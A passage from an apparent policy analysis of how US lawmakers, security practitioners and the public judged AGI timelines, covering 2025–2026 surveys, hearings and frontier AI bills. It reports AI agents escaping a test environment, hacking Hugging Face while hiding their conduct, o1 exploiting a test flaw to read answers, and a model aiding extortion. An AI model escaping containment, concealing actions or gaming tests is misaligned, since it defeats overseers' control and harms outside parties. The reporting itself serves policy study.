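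The main evidence was a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could doubt that larger versions of existing models would be enough and still expect someone to develop whatever else was needed within ten years. Salvaggio was still right that most researchers did not think AGI was imminent, as other surveys that asked directly about dates had shown.

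It is less clear that policymakers thought otherwise. The only official whose views on AGI Salvaggio examines is Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, whose definition of it shifted during an interview. A better example came two months later, in May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to retract the claim, which gave a much earlier date than most researchers expected. But "approach human reasoning" is vague enough that the models of late 2026 arguably meet that description in mathematics and programming, though not in work that depends on judgment.

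In January 2026 Yann LeCun gave British parliamentarians the sceptical case in person. He had recently left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he stood to gain commercially if language models proved limited, as Clark did if they proved capable. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the meeting, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), LeCun said that machines fool people into thinking they are intelligent because they handle language well. He argued that language is simple compared with the messy data of the physical world because it is a sequence of separate symbols. He compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915.

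The first jet aircraft flew in 1939. Taken literally, the comparison would put superintelligence in about 2050, close to the date by which the surveyed researchers expected human-level AI, so it is an ordinary forecast among experts. Whether parliamentarians can safely ignore something that may be 24 years away depends on how long they would need to prepare. Over the rest of 2026, software agents improved much faster than a listener might have guessed from LeCun's remarks. However, METR's tasks all take place on computers, so they do not test his main claim, which is about the physical world.

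Salvaggio's criticism applies to a few officials. Most members of Congress had said nothing to suggest they expected AGI, and neither the Action Plan nor the attempt to suspend state laws depended on that expectation. Clark and von der Leyen expected AGI-like systems much sooner than most researchers did, but an official who listened to them would have been better prepared for the software agents of 2026 than one who listened only to LeCun.

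### Congress in April 2026

Two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable on AI on 16 April 2026. Their chairmen wanted to hear how AI could "promote American dominance" and how Congress could remove obstacles to growth, according to the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable* (2026). Many members had other concerns, partly because Anthropic had just limited access to its Mythos model over its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

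Robert Atkinson, who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, did not think AI would kill anyone, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. He saw AI as a technology like electricity or computing. ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026) gives an example in which AI raises productivity growth by one percentage point a year, making the American economy 22% larger by 2045. That would be a very good result for an ordinary technology, but far less than one would expect from machines that could do nearly all human work.

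Burlison, who was on zroe1's list of members who took AGI seriously, praised a company's automated factories as "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen" and asked how districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits before "the house is on fire".

Congressional aides were similarly doubtful. Punchbowl News surveyed senior staff from 6 to 24 April, according to its article *Democratic Hill aides*. Its slides, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, show that only 11% thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended in January 2027 (18% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats). The slides do not give the number of respondents. In an earlier Punchbowl News survey, from no later than May 2024, 13% had expected AI regulation that year. The aides were not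 estimating what AI could do, but their answers are evidence about the response lag. During the two years between the surveys, the time horizon grew more than a hundredfold, while the people who draft the laws remained about as doubtful that Congress would pass one on AI.

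## Mid-2026: what 111 national security practitioners expected

*AI and the Future of National Security*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, provides the best evidence on what American security officials expected of AI in 2026. Between 30 April and 15 July, 111 people answered more than 70 questions for it in confidence, without the public audience that members of Congress have at a hearing.

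IST invited 350 people, found through its professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and offered each $150. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87% of those who took part were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 21% in an intelligence agency. The group included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Of all participants, 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the survey.

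### When they expected AGI

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". Intelligence meant the ability to reason, adapt to new situations and solve complex problems, and expertise in particular fields. An "ASI-like" system, the survey's term for superintelligence, would significantly surpass people in all domains. Neither definition requires the system to be on sale, to cost less than a human worker or to do physical work.

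Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AGI would exist. These are the respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and IST treated the 50th as the respondent's best guess. Someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050 sees an 80% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2050. A wider gap between the first and last years means the respondent is less sure.

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032. 63% expected it by then, and 80% by 2035. The median date by which they were 90% confident it would arrive was 2040. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, and the median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years. (The median of individual gaps can differ from the six years between the two median dates.) Twenty respondents thought AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence. If the 2038 figure excludes them,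 the median for the whole group is somewhat later.

These are rough guesses. Nineteen of the 111 practitioners gave their three years in an impossible order, such as a 90% date before the 50% date. Two of them had reversed the labels, which IST corrected. For the other 17, IST kept only the middle year.

Respondents disagreed about whether anyone would see AGI coming. Asked if reliable warning signs would precede it, 39% were confident and 39% were sceptical.

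### Loss of control and catastrophe

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but a quarter of respondents said 15% or less, and another quarter said 75% or more.

IST's publicity misstated this result. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in the web summary that 33% of respondents expected loss of control, which confuses a probability with a share of people. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years, although most of them thought it less likely than not.

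Respondents may have disagreed partly because they interpreted "outside human control" differently. One might count an AI agent that gets around its restrictions for an afternoon, as several did in incidents that companies disclosed soon after the survey closed. Another might count only a permanent loss of control, and so give a much lower figure.

The question about catastrophe was more precise, asking for the chance that AI would cause an event killing more than 10 million people before 2050. About 40% of respondents put this at 5% or more, and 26% at 10% or more. Most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. The typical respondent therefore thought a loss of control was fairly likely but did not expect it to kill millions.

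AI researchers have given higher figures for the worst outcomes. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That question covers more than extinction, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the security practitioners' answer, but the practitioners do not seem unusually alarmed.

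The survey's most quoted result is that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, and fewer than a third of the full sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, such as 1% to 5%, and might have put the risk slightly below their limit if the survey had asked for exact numbers. The other 25 put the risk in a higher range than the one they considered acceptable. Almost a quarter of those asked for an acceptable level said they were too uncertain to name one.

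### What they thought AI could already do

Forty-two people, mostly specialists, answered the cybersecurity questions. Of these, 92% believed AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82% believed agents could match human experts on specific tasks. Only weeks before the survey opened, Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, which supported these beliefs. The risk they took most seriously was AI that finds vulnerabilities and turns them into attacks, which 52% rated critical.

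Only 10% gave that rating to automated content analysis, roughly the use of AI to read large amounts of material in support of an attack. Mauro reports that Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the survey, said at the launch event that this surprised her because models are very good at such analysis and attackers already use it. In a case from August 2025 that supports her view, a criminal used Anthropic's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. Anthropic reported that its model had read the stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand.

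Despite the low rating, respondents knew that AI could read and analyse at scale. In the full sample, 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data, and 73% named intelligence analysis as one of the functions that could benefit most from AI. The cybersecurity group gave the low rating because they were judging how much harm hackers could do with this ability, and reading stolen files matters only after someone has broken in to get them.

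Only 25 people answered the questions on biological and chemical weapons. A third of them, about eight people, thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon. Another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the launch event that 70% thought AI already raised the risk and 33% thought it soon would, but the 70% is the two groups combined. Hopkins also said there was more agreement about the danger among respondents than among people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories.

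Existing tests gave some support to the eight. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 44% of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, while expert virologists averaged 22%. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI models had designed complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. These results concern knowledge and design, but one respondent wrote that designing a pathogen is "not nearly as important" as being able to grow, store and spread it. Neither test measured whether AI helps with those steps, so they could not establish that AI already raised the risk, though the claim was plausible.

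Many respondents expected AGI early but had a low opinion of the systems they already had. Some wrote that current models were too error-prone to use without detailed human checking. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted a related complaint, that the government has no reliable way to test what AI companies tell it about their products. Nearly all respondents (96%) wanted any decision to use nuclear weapons left to people. These views are consistent with expecting AGI by 2032 if one also expects reliability to improve quickly.

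### Why their dates were earlier than other experts'

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they cite only two sources for this. One is a model from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for expecting very fast progress. The other is a question about "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a forecasting website. To qualify, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. A system could do all this and still fall far short of human level in other domains.

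The practitioners' forecasts fall toward the early end of the wider range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), an April review of the field, reports that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power centre on the 2030s, while surveys of experts give later dates.

| Who answered | When | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
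| IST's practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| IST's practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains | 2038 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit | 2050, if it happens this century |

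Different definitions could explain much of the 15 to 18 years between the practitioners' AGI date and the experts' dates. "Human-level knowledge and intelligence" could describe a system that knows as much as a professional and reasons as well, but is too unreliable or expensive to replace one. Small changes in wording have shifted forecasts by more than this. The researchers gave 2047 as the date when AI could do every task, but 2116 for every occupation.

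But the practitioners' answers about superintelligence show that definitions don't explain the whole difference. The practitioners expected an AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains in 2038. Such an AI should be able to outperform top professionals at desk work, which the expert panel expected 12 years later. The panel's conditions on cost and availability and the 20 practitioners who said "never" may each explain a few of those years. They are unlikely to explain all 12, so the practitioners probably did expect faster progress than the panel. The panel answered in the same spring as the practitioners, so the timing of the surveys can't explain the difference. The researchers, however, answered in 2023, before reasoning models existed, and might give an earlier date now.

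### How much the sample skews the results

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their convenience sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. About 70 of the 111 respondents expected AGI by 2032, but the share among everyone IST invited could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 239 people who didn't complete the survey agreed, to 88%, if all of them did. This range applies only to the people IST chose to invite.

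When IST asked respondents what the national security community most misunderstood about AI, the most common answer was that it underestimated the speed of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought leaders overestimated what AI can do now and underestimated how hard it is to build into military equipment. If the most common answer is right, most security officials would have given later dates than the respondents did, so 2032 cannot be taken as the view of the whole community.

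Several respondents were skeptical, however, and called AGI a useless concept for policy or blamed companies for bending its definition to attract investment. Still, the survey shows that by mid-2026 a substantial group of experienced security officials expected human-level AI within about six years. In 2016 the White House had thought it was at least decades away.

### The intelligence agencies' assessment

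Six weeks before the survey opened, the American intelligence agencies published their joint view of threats to the country in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). It calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says people must keep control of the machines. According to the assessment, armies have already used AI to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and analysts use it to interpret very large datasets. It names China as the most capable competitor. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, argues that the agencies now see AI as changing competition among all countries, not only as a capability of individual adversaries. Some of IST's respondents wanted officials to think this way, and complained that they still saw AI as a tool to buy.

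The assessment's AI section does not mention AGI or forecast how capable AI will become. One reason is that the document mainly covers the following year's threats, but the agencies looked further ahead on other subjects. They projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, three years after the median practitioner expected AGI. They may have made AI forecasts in classified work, or may have failed to agree on any, so the omission does not show that they thought AGI was far off.

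AI's absence from the chapters on near-term dangers is harder to explain. The AI section of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's document briefly mentions AI in cyber operations, but the cyber section does not mention AI. Neither does the section on weapons of mass destruction, although it discusses advances in biotechnology. Both subjects fall within the one-year period, and Anthropic restricted Mythos within weeks. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went further in person, telling senators that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats and citing the extortion case of August 2025 (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

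The assessment and the survey differ most on disinformation. IST's respondents ranked automated disinformation second among AI's threats to national security, with 51% placing it in their top three. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful discussion of it in the assessment or at the Senate hearing, although intelligence leaders had spoken about it at length in 2024. The technology for producing disinformation had improved since then, but the Trump administration had closed or cut back government efforts to counter it, so the omission probably reflects a change of policy more than a belief that the threat had shrunk.

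## April to December 2026: incidents, warnings from company staff and the political reaction

In early April 2026, weeks after the intelligence agencies left AI out of the cyber section of their threat assessment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software about as well as skilled human hackers. Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first.

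Officials already had some warning from the AI-assisted extortion case of August 2025, which Tulsi Gabbard had described to senators in March, but Mythos changed at least one legislator's plans. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill that would override state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities were a reason. Their 269-page draft, released on 4 June, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already drawn Trahan considerable criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

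Days earlier, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. The White House remained sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The reviews began in August, but by mid-September the government had explained the process to only a handful of companies, and a nonprofit was suing for the details.

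### The summer incidents

In July more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped the company's test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The agents were looking for answers to the assignment OpenAI had given them and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. By early September, Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged break-ins by their own systems.

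Nobody in government could have known about the July break-in before OpenAI did, but the behaviour behind it had already been reported publicly. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1, blocked by a fault in a hacking test, had exploited a weakness in the test's set-up to read the answer. Members of Congress had also heard warnings in person from Sam Altman in May 2023 and Jack Clark in June 2025.

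Two House bills on frontier models appeared on 23 July. One came from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research at the 2025 hearing. It would require companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The other was the FRONTIER Act, a shorter version of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. It would require audits and incident reports but evidently didn't address keeping a model inside its test environment, because a month later Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, who had backed the June draft, was trying to add language on this. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his request to the Hugging Face incident.

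Senators took longer to respond. In September, Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and called its conduct "reckless". The same month, John Kennedy announced an AI kill switch bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), 40 months after Altman had told him that an AI might be able to escape.

### Coxon's warning

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up shares in the company. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk said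 within hours that they agreed, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

Coxon's post was testimony about what AI developers believed, much of it already public, and contained no new facts about what AI could do. The heads of the leading labs had signed a statement on extinction in May 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI company employees, including chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the July statement prompted a bill that would have a Commerce Department centre track how much AI research was being done by AI systems.

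Coxon's warning drew a much larger response. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Coxon had given up shares to issue the warning, which made it harder to suspect of being marketing, and had given a date, which the 2023 statement had not. The summer's incidents had also made loss of control easier to imagine. Five days before the warning, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. In 2016 Brockman had told senators that general AI could be ten to a hundred years away, so his claim came at the early end of that range.

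Two other participants in the 2016 hearing were now negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar: Ted Cruz, who had joked about Skynet, and John Thune, who had become Senate majority leader. Sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) said Coxon's resignation was a large part of their motive. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Nearly three months later, the bill was not among the serious frontier AI bills that Transformer counted in Congress.

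### What members believed in September

Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar of Texas took the most drastic position by proposing a ban on superintelligence. They announced it on 3 September, so Coxon cannot have prompted it, and Sanders's office cited the summer incidents. The bill, unveiled on 23 September, covers AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

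Sanders and Casar assumed that superintelligence was close enough to need a ban now. Their bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive people. The agents that hid their conduct from OpenAI in July arguably had that capacity already, so the ban might cover existing models.

At the other end, the ranking Democrat on a House committee, speaking to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject when the committee could "do that work for me". Ruben Gallego, Lieu and Bill Foster were also promoting such a committee, but their aim was to give Congress a body that could concentrate on AI. Members could therefore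 agree on the committee while disagreeing about whether the danger was serious.

Several Republicans doubted the companies' motives. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports that Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency" and asked why executives who feared their own technology did not simply stop. He was partly disputing how urgent the danger was. His question is fair, but a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and Amodei had asked all of them to slow down. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big firms of wanting regulation that would keep smaller ones out. Someone could share that suspicion and still think AI very dangerous, since a company can gain from a rule that is also needed.

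Other members accepted there was a problem but doubted that Congress could solve it. Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought AI needed a kill switch but said Congress lacked the expertise to direct a new technology. Obernolte wanted to act soon, calling the summer incidents "warning shots" and fearing a "Chernobyl moment". Moran co-sponsored the kill switch bill but asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

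Adam Schiff of California was unusual in saying openly that his view of the pace of progress had changed. On 13 September he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that AI was advancing "far more rapidly than we originally assumed it would". He had spent four years learning about AI from companies and researchers, and was "not sure everyone in Congress has been doing the same". Most of the September statements concerned danger and what to do about it, so they are clearer evidence of alarm than of any revised estimate of what AI could do or how fast it was improving.

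House leaders scheduled no broad action on AI. When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before a six-week break for the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a data-centre bill but warned that an emergency session on AI, which Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna had requested, would "lose the race to China". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in the Senate, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had run the May 2023 hearing together, pressed leaders for a vote on their own bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor.

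### Trump, the task force and the summits

Trump wrote on 14 September that AI's threat to humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Obernolte took this as an attack on excessive regulation rather than on all oversight. Trump's speech to the United Nations eight days later fits that interpretation. In it he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Trump was using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI, because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The remark therefore shows that he thought AI mattered enormously, but not that he expected machines to far exceed people.

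In early October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members included JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It was also supposed to prevent overregulation (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*), and it had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

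The task force soon asked more of companies than its mandate suggested. By 16 October it had told AI labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Later it gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. By then, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a proposed licensing law as formalizing what the administration was already doing.

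In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). The two remarks are consistent if the guardrails are few and light. Both are harder to reconcile with "hoax", because a danger that does not exist would not need guardrails or careful management.

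Trump seems to have changed his position more than his beliefs. Throughout the autumn he treated AI as extremely powerful and as a race with China, but in these statements he didn't say what AI systems could do or when they might exceed people. He may have shifted partly for electoral reasons, since the midterms were on 3 November and Foster said voters often named AI as their top issue. The demands for incident reports and auditors are better evidence of belief. They suggest that some administration officials had concluded that companies could lose control of their agents and might not promptly disclose it.

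Trump also met Xi Jinping twice that autumn. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Such a channel makes sense only if officials think an AI failure in one country could endanger or alarm the other, a possibility Jill Tokuda had raised at the 2025 House hearing.

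The November meeting in Shenzhen is harder to interpret. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, which she also reported, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in the written statements. China's wording repeats the concern for control that Xi had expressed in 2025, but it doesn't show how soon Chinese leaders expected that control to become difficult.

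### The bills of December

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals are based on different assumptions about the source of the danger.

| Proposal | Sponsors and status | Main control | What it assumes about AI |
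|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte no longer a formal sponsor | Tests by independent organizations; no binding federal safety standards | Outside testers can find dangerous abilities, and developers can mostly choose their own safeguards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat); announced 3 December | Government approval before release, based on tests by independent organizations | Testers can find dangerous abilities before release, the point at which the state most needs control |
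| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican); discussion draft | Government testers inside companies, binding standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Models can be dangerous before release and may soon speed up the development of their successors |

The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to the summer's incidents. Jacobs complained of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer cited "recent AI incidents" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The July break-in began during a test inside OpenAI, so a rule requiring approval only at release would not have prevented it. The SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model internally and make developers liable for unintended harm their models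 cause to third parties.

It is also the first bill to deal directly with AI that automates AI research, as Hashim and colleagues point out. Regulators could require companies to keep capability growth within limits and maintain meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let regulators ban fully automated research. Moran had raised the subject in Congress 17 months earlier. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

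The FRONTIER Act relies on older assumptions, from Biden's 2023 order. Like the order, its July version set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model and ignored the computation a model uses while answering, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that version "a visibility bill at heart", although it also contained an emergency power. Visibility would have helped in July, when OpenAI itself was slow to discover the problem.

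All three proposals depend on tests that reveal what a model can and will do. The sponsors would assign this work to government testers or independent organizations, but changing who runs a test does not make hidden behaviour of the kind Clark described in 2025 easier to find.

Some of the changes in the proposals since June had nothing to do with AI capability. Trahan's June draft and the Senate negotiators' September draft would both have overridden state laws, but none of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws. AI improved a great deal in those six months, but that alone does not determine whether states or Congress should regulate it. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups had pressed Senate leaders not to override stronger state laws, and Democrats had since won control of the next Congress.

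### Did belief lag shorten?

The length of the lag depends on whether one measures from the first good public evidence of an ability or from the event that drew attention to it. The table counts calendar months from each starting point to the first clear sign that a member of Congress had recognised the change.

| What had become possible | Early public evidence | Event that drew attention | Recognition in Congress | Months from evidence | Months from event |
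|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model doing many kinds of job | GPT-3, June 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Hirono's objection to regulating by use, May 2023 | 35 | 6 |
| AI doing much of a skilled hacker's work | Extortion case, August 2025 | Mythos, April 2026 | Trahan's support for a bill, June 2026 | 10 | 2 |
| Agents breaking out of tests | o1's workaround, September 2024 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Subramanyam's containment language, August 2026 | 23 | 1 |

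Both measures fell. The improvement after a dramatic event is clearer, though companies had announced Mythos and the July incident as dangers, whereas OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a product to try. What counts as early evidence is also a matter of judgment. In 2024 o1 did a small version of what a thousand agents did in 2026, and a legislator who ignored it had not missed the later ability itself.

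Officials' delay in recognising AI developments shortened much less relative to the speed of AI progress. Congress took about 5.4 doublings of the time horizon to recognise what GPT-3 had shown about general-purpose models, at METR's doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. Members took 23 months to recognise the danger shown by o1's workaround, or about 5.3 doublings at the 131-day rate for models since 2023. The second delay was a year shorter, but AI improved by about as much during it as during the first.

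These dates also mark when the first members of Congress acted, and the rest were often well behind. In September a senior Democrat was still dismissing Coxon's warning and preferred to leave the subject to a future committee. By December, eight months after Mythos, the executive branch had moved from August's voluntary review to compulsory-sounding deadlines for auditors, but Congress had passed none of the frontier bills.

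## How public beliefs compare with those of officials

In 2018 Americans expected human-level AI far sooner than AI researchers had in 2016. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults and published the forecasts in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, including answering the "subtle common-sense questions" a travel agent gets. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method from the 2016 survey of researchers, the public gave a 50% chance by 2026, while the researchers had given the same chance by 2061.

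The researchers had answered a stricter question, about machines that beat all human workers at every task. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained a 35-year gap, because a 2017 pilot survey, which they wrote had used the researchers' own definition, had produced similar results. But the wording they quote from the pilot requires AI to be only as capable as "an average human being", which is also a less strict standard. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, whose work they cite, provides better evidence. He surveyed both AI experts and readers of a news article about AI, and the readers' median date was 2039, 22 years before the experts'.

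Some of the remaining gap may come from respondents who didn't know and answered "about 50%", as they might have for any year. The curve-fitting turns a 50% answer for 2028 into a ten-year timeline. Half of the respondents gave a probability between 30% and 70% for 2028.

The date the public predicted has arrived, and machines still fall short of doing almost all economically relevant tasks, many of which are physical. The researchers have since moved their predicted date up by 14 years, so the public's forecast may prove closer than the researchers' original one. That would not show that people in 2018 understood the technology better than the people building it.

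### What people mean by AGI

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked a nationally representative sample of about 1,100 US adults when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would be created. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others. The institute deliberately gave no definitions. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for nearly the same thing, so the difference between those two answers probably came from how respondents interpreted the words. They could have taken "general" intelligence to mean something ChatGPT almost had, and anyone who thought AGI already existed would give a very short timeline.

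People distinguish more carefully between levels of AI capability when a survey explains its terms. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults, conducted for the Future of Life Institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The pollsters described "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, though very few thought that either would never exist. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although the pollsters had just told them that many researchers believed this could happen within months or even weeks.

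### Tests of knowledge

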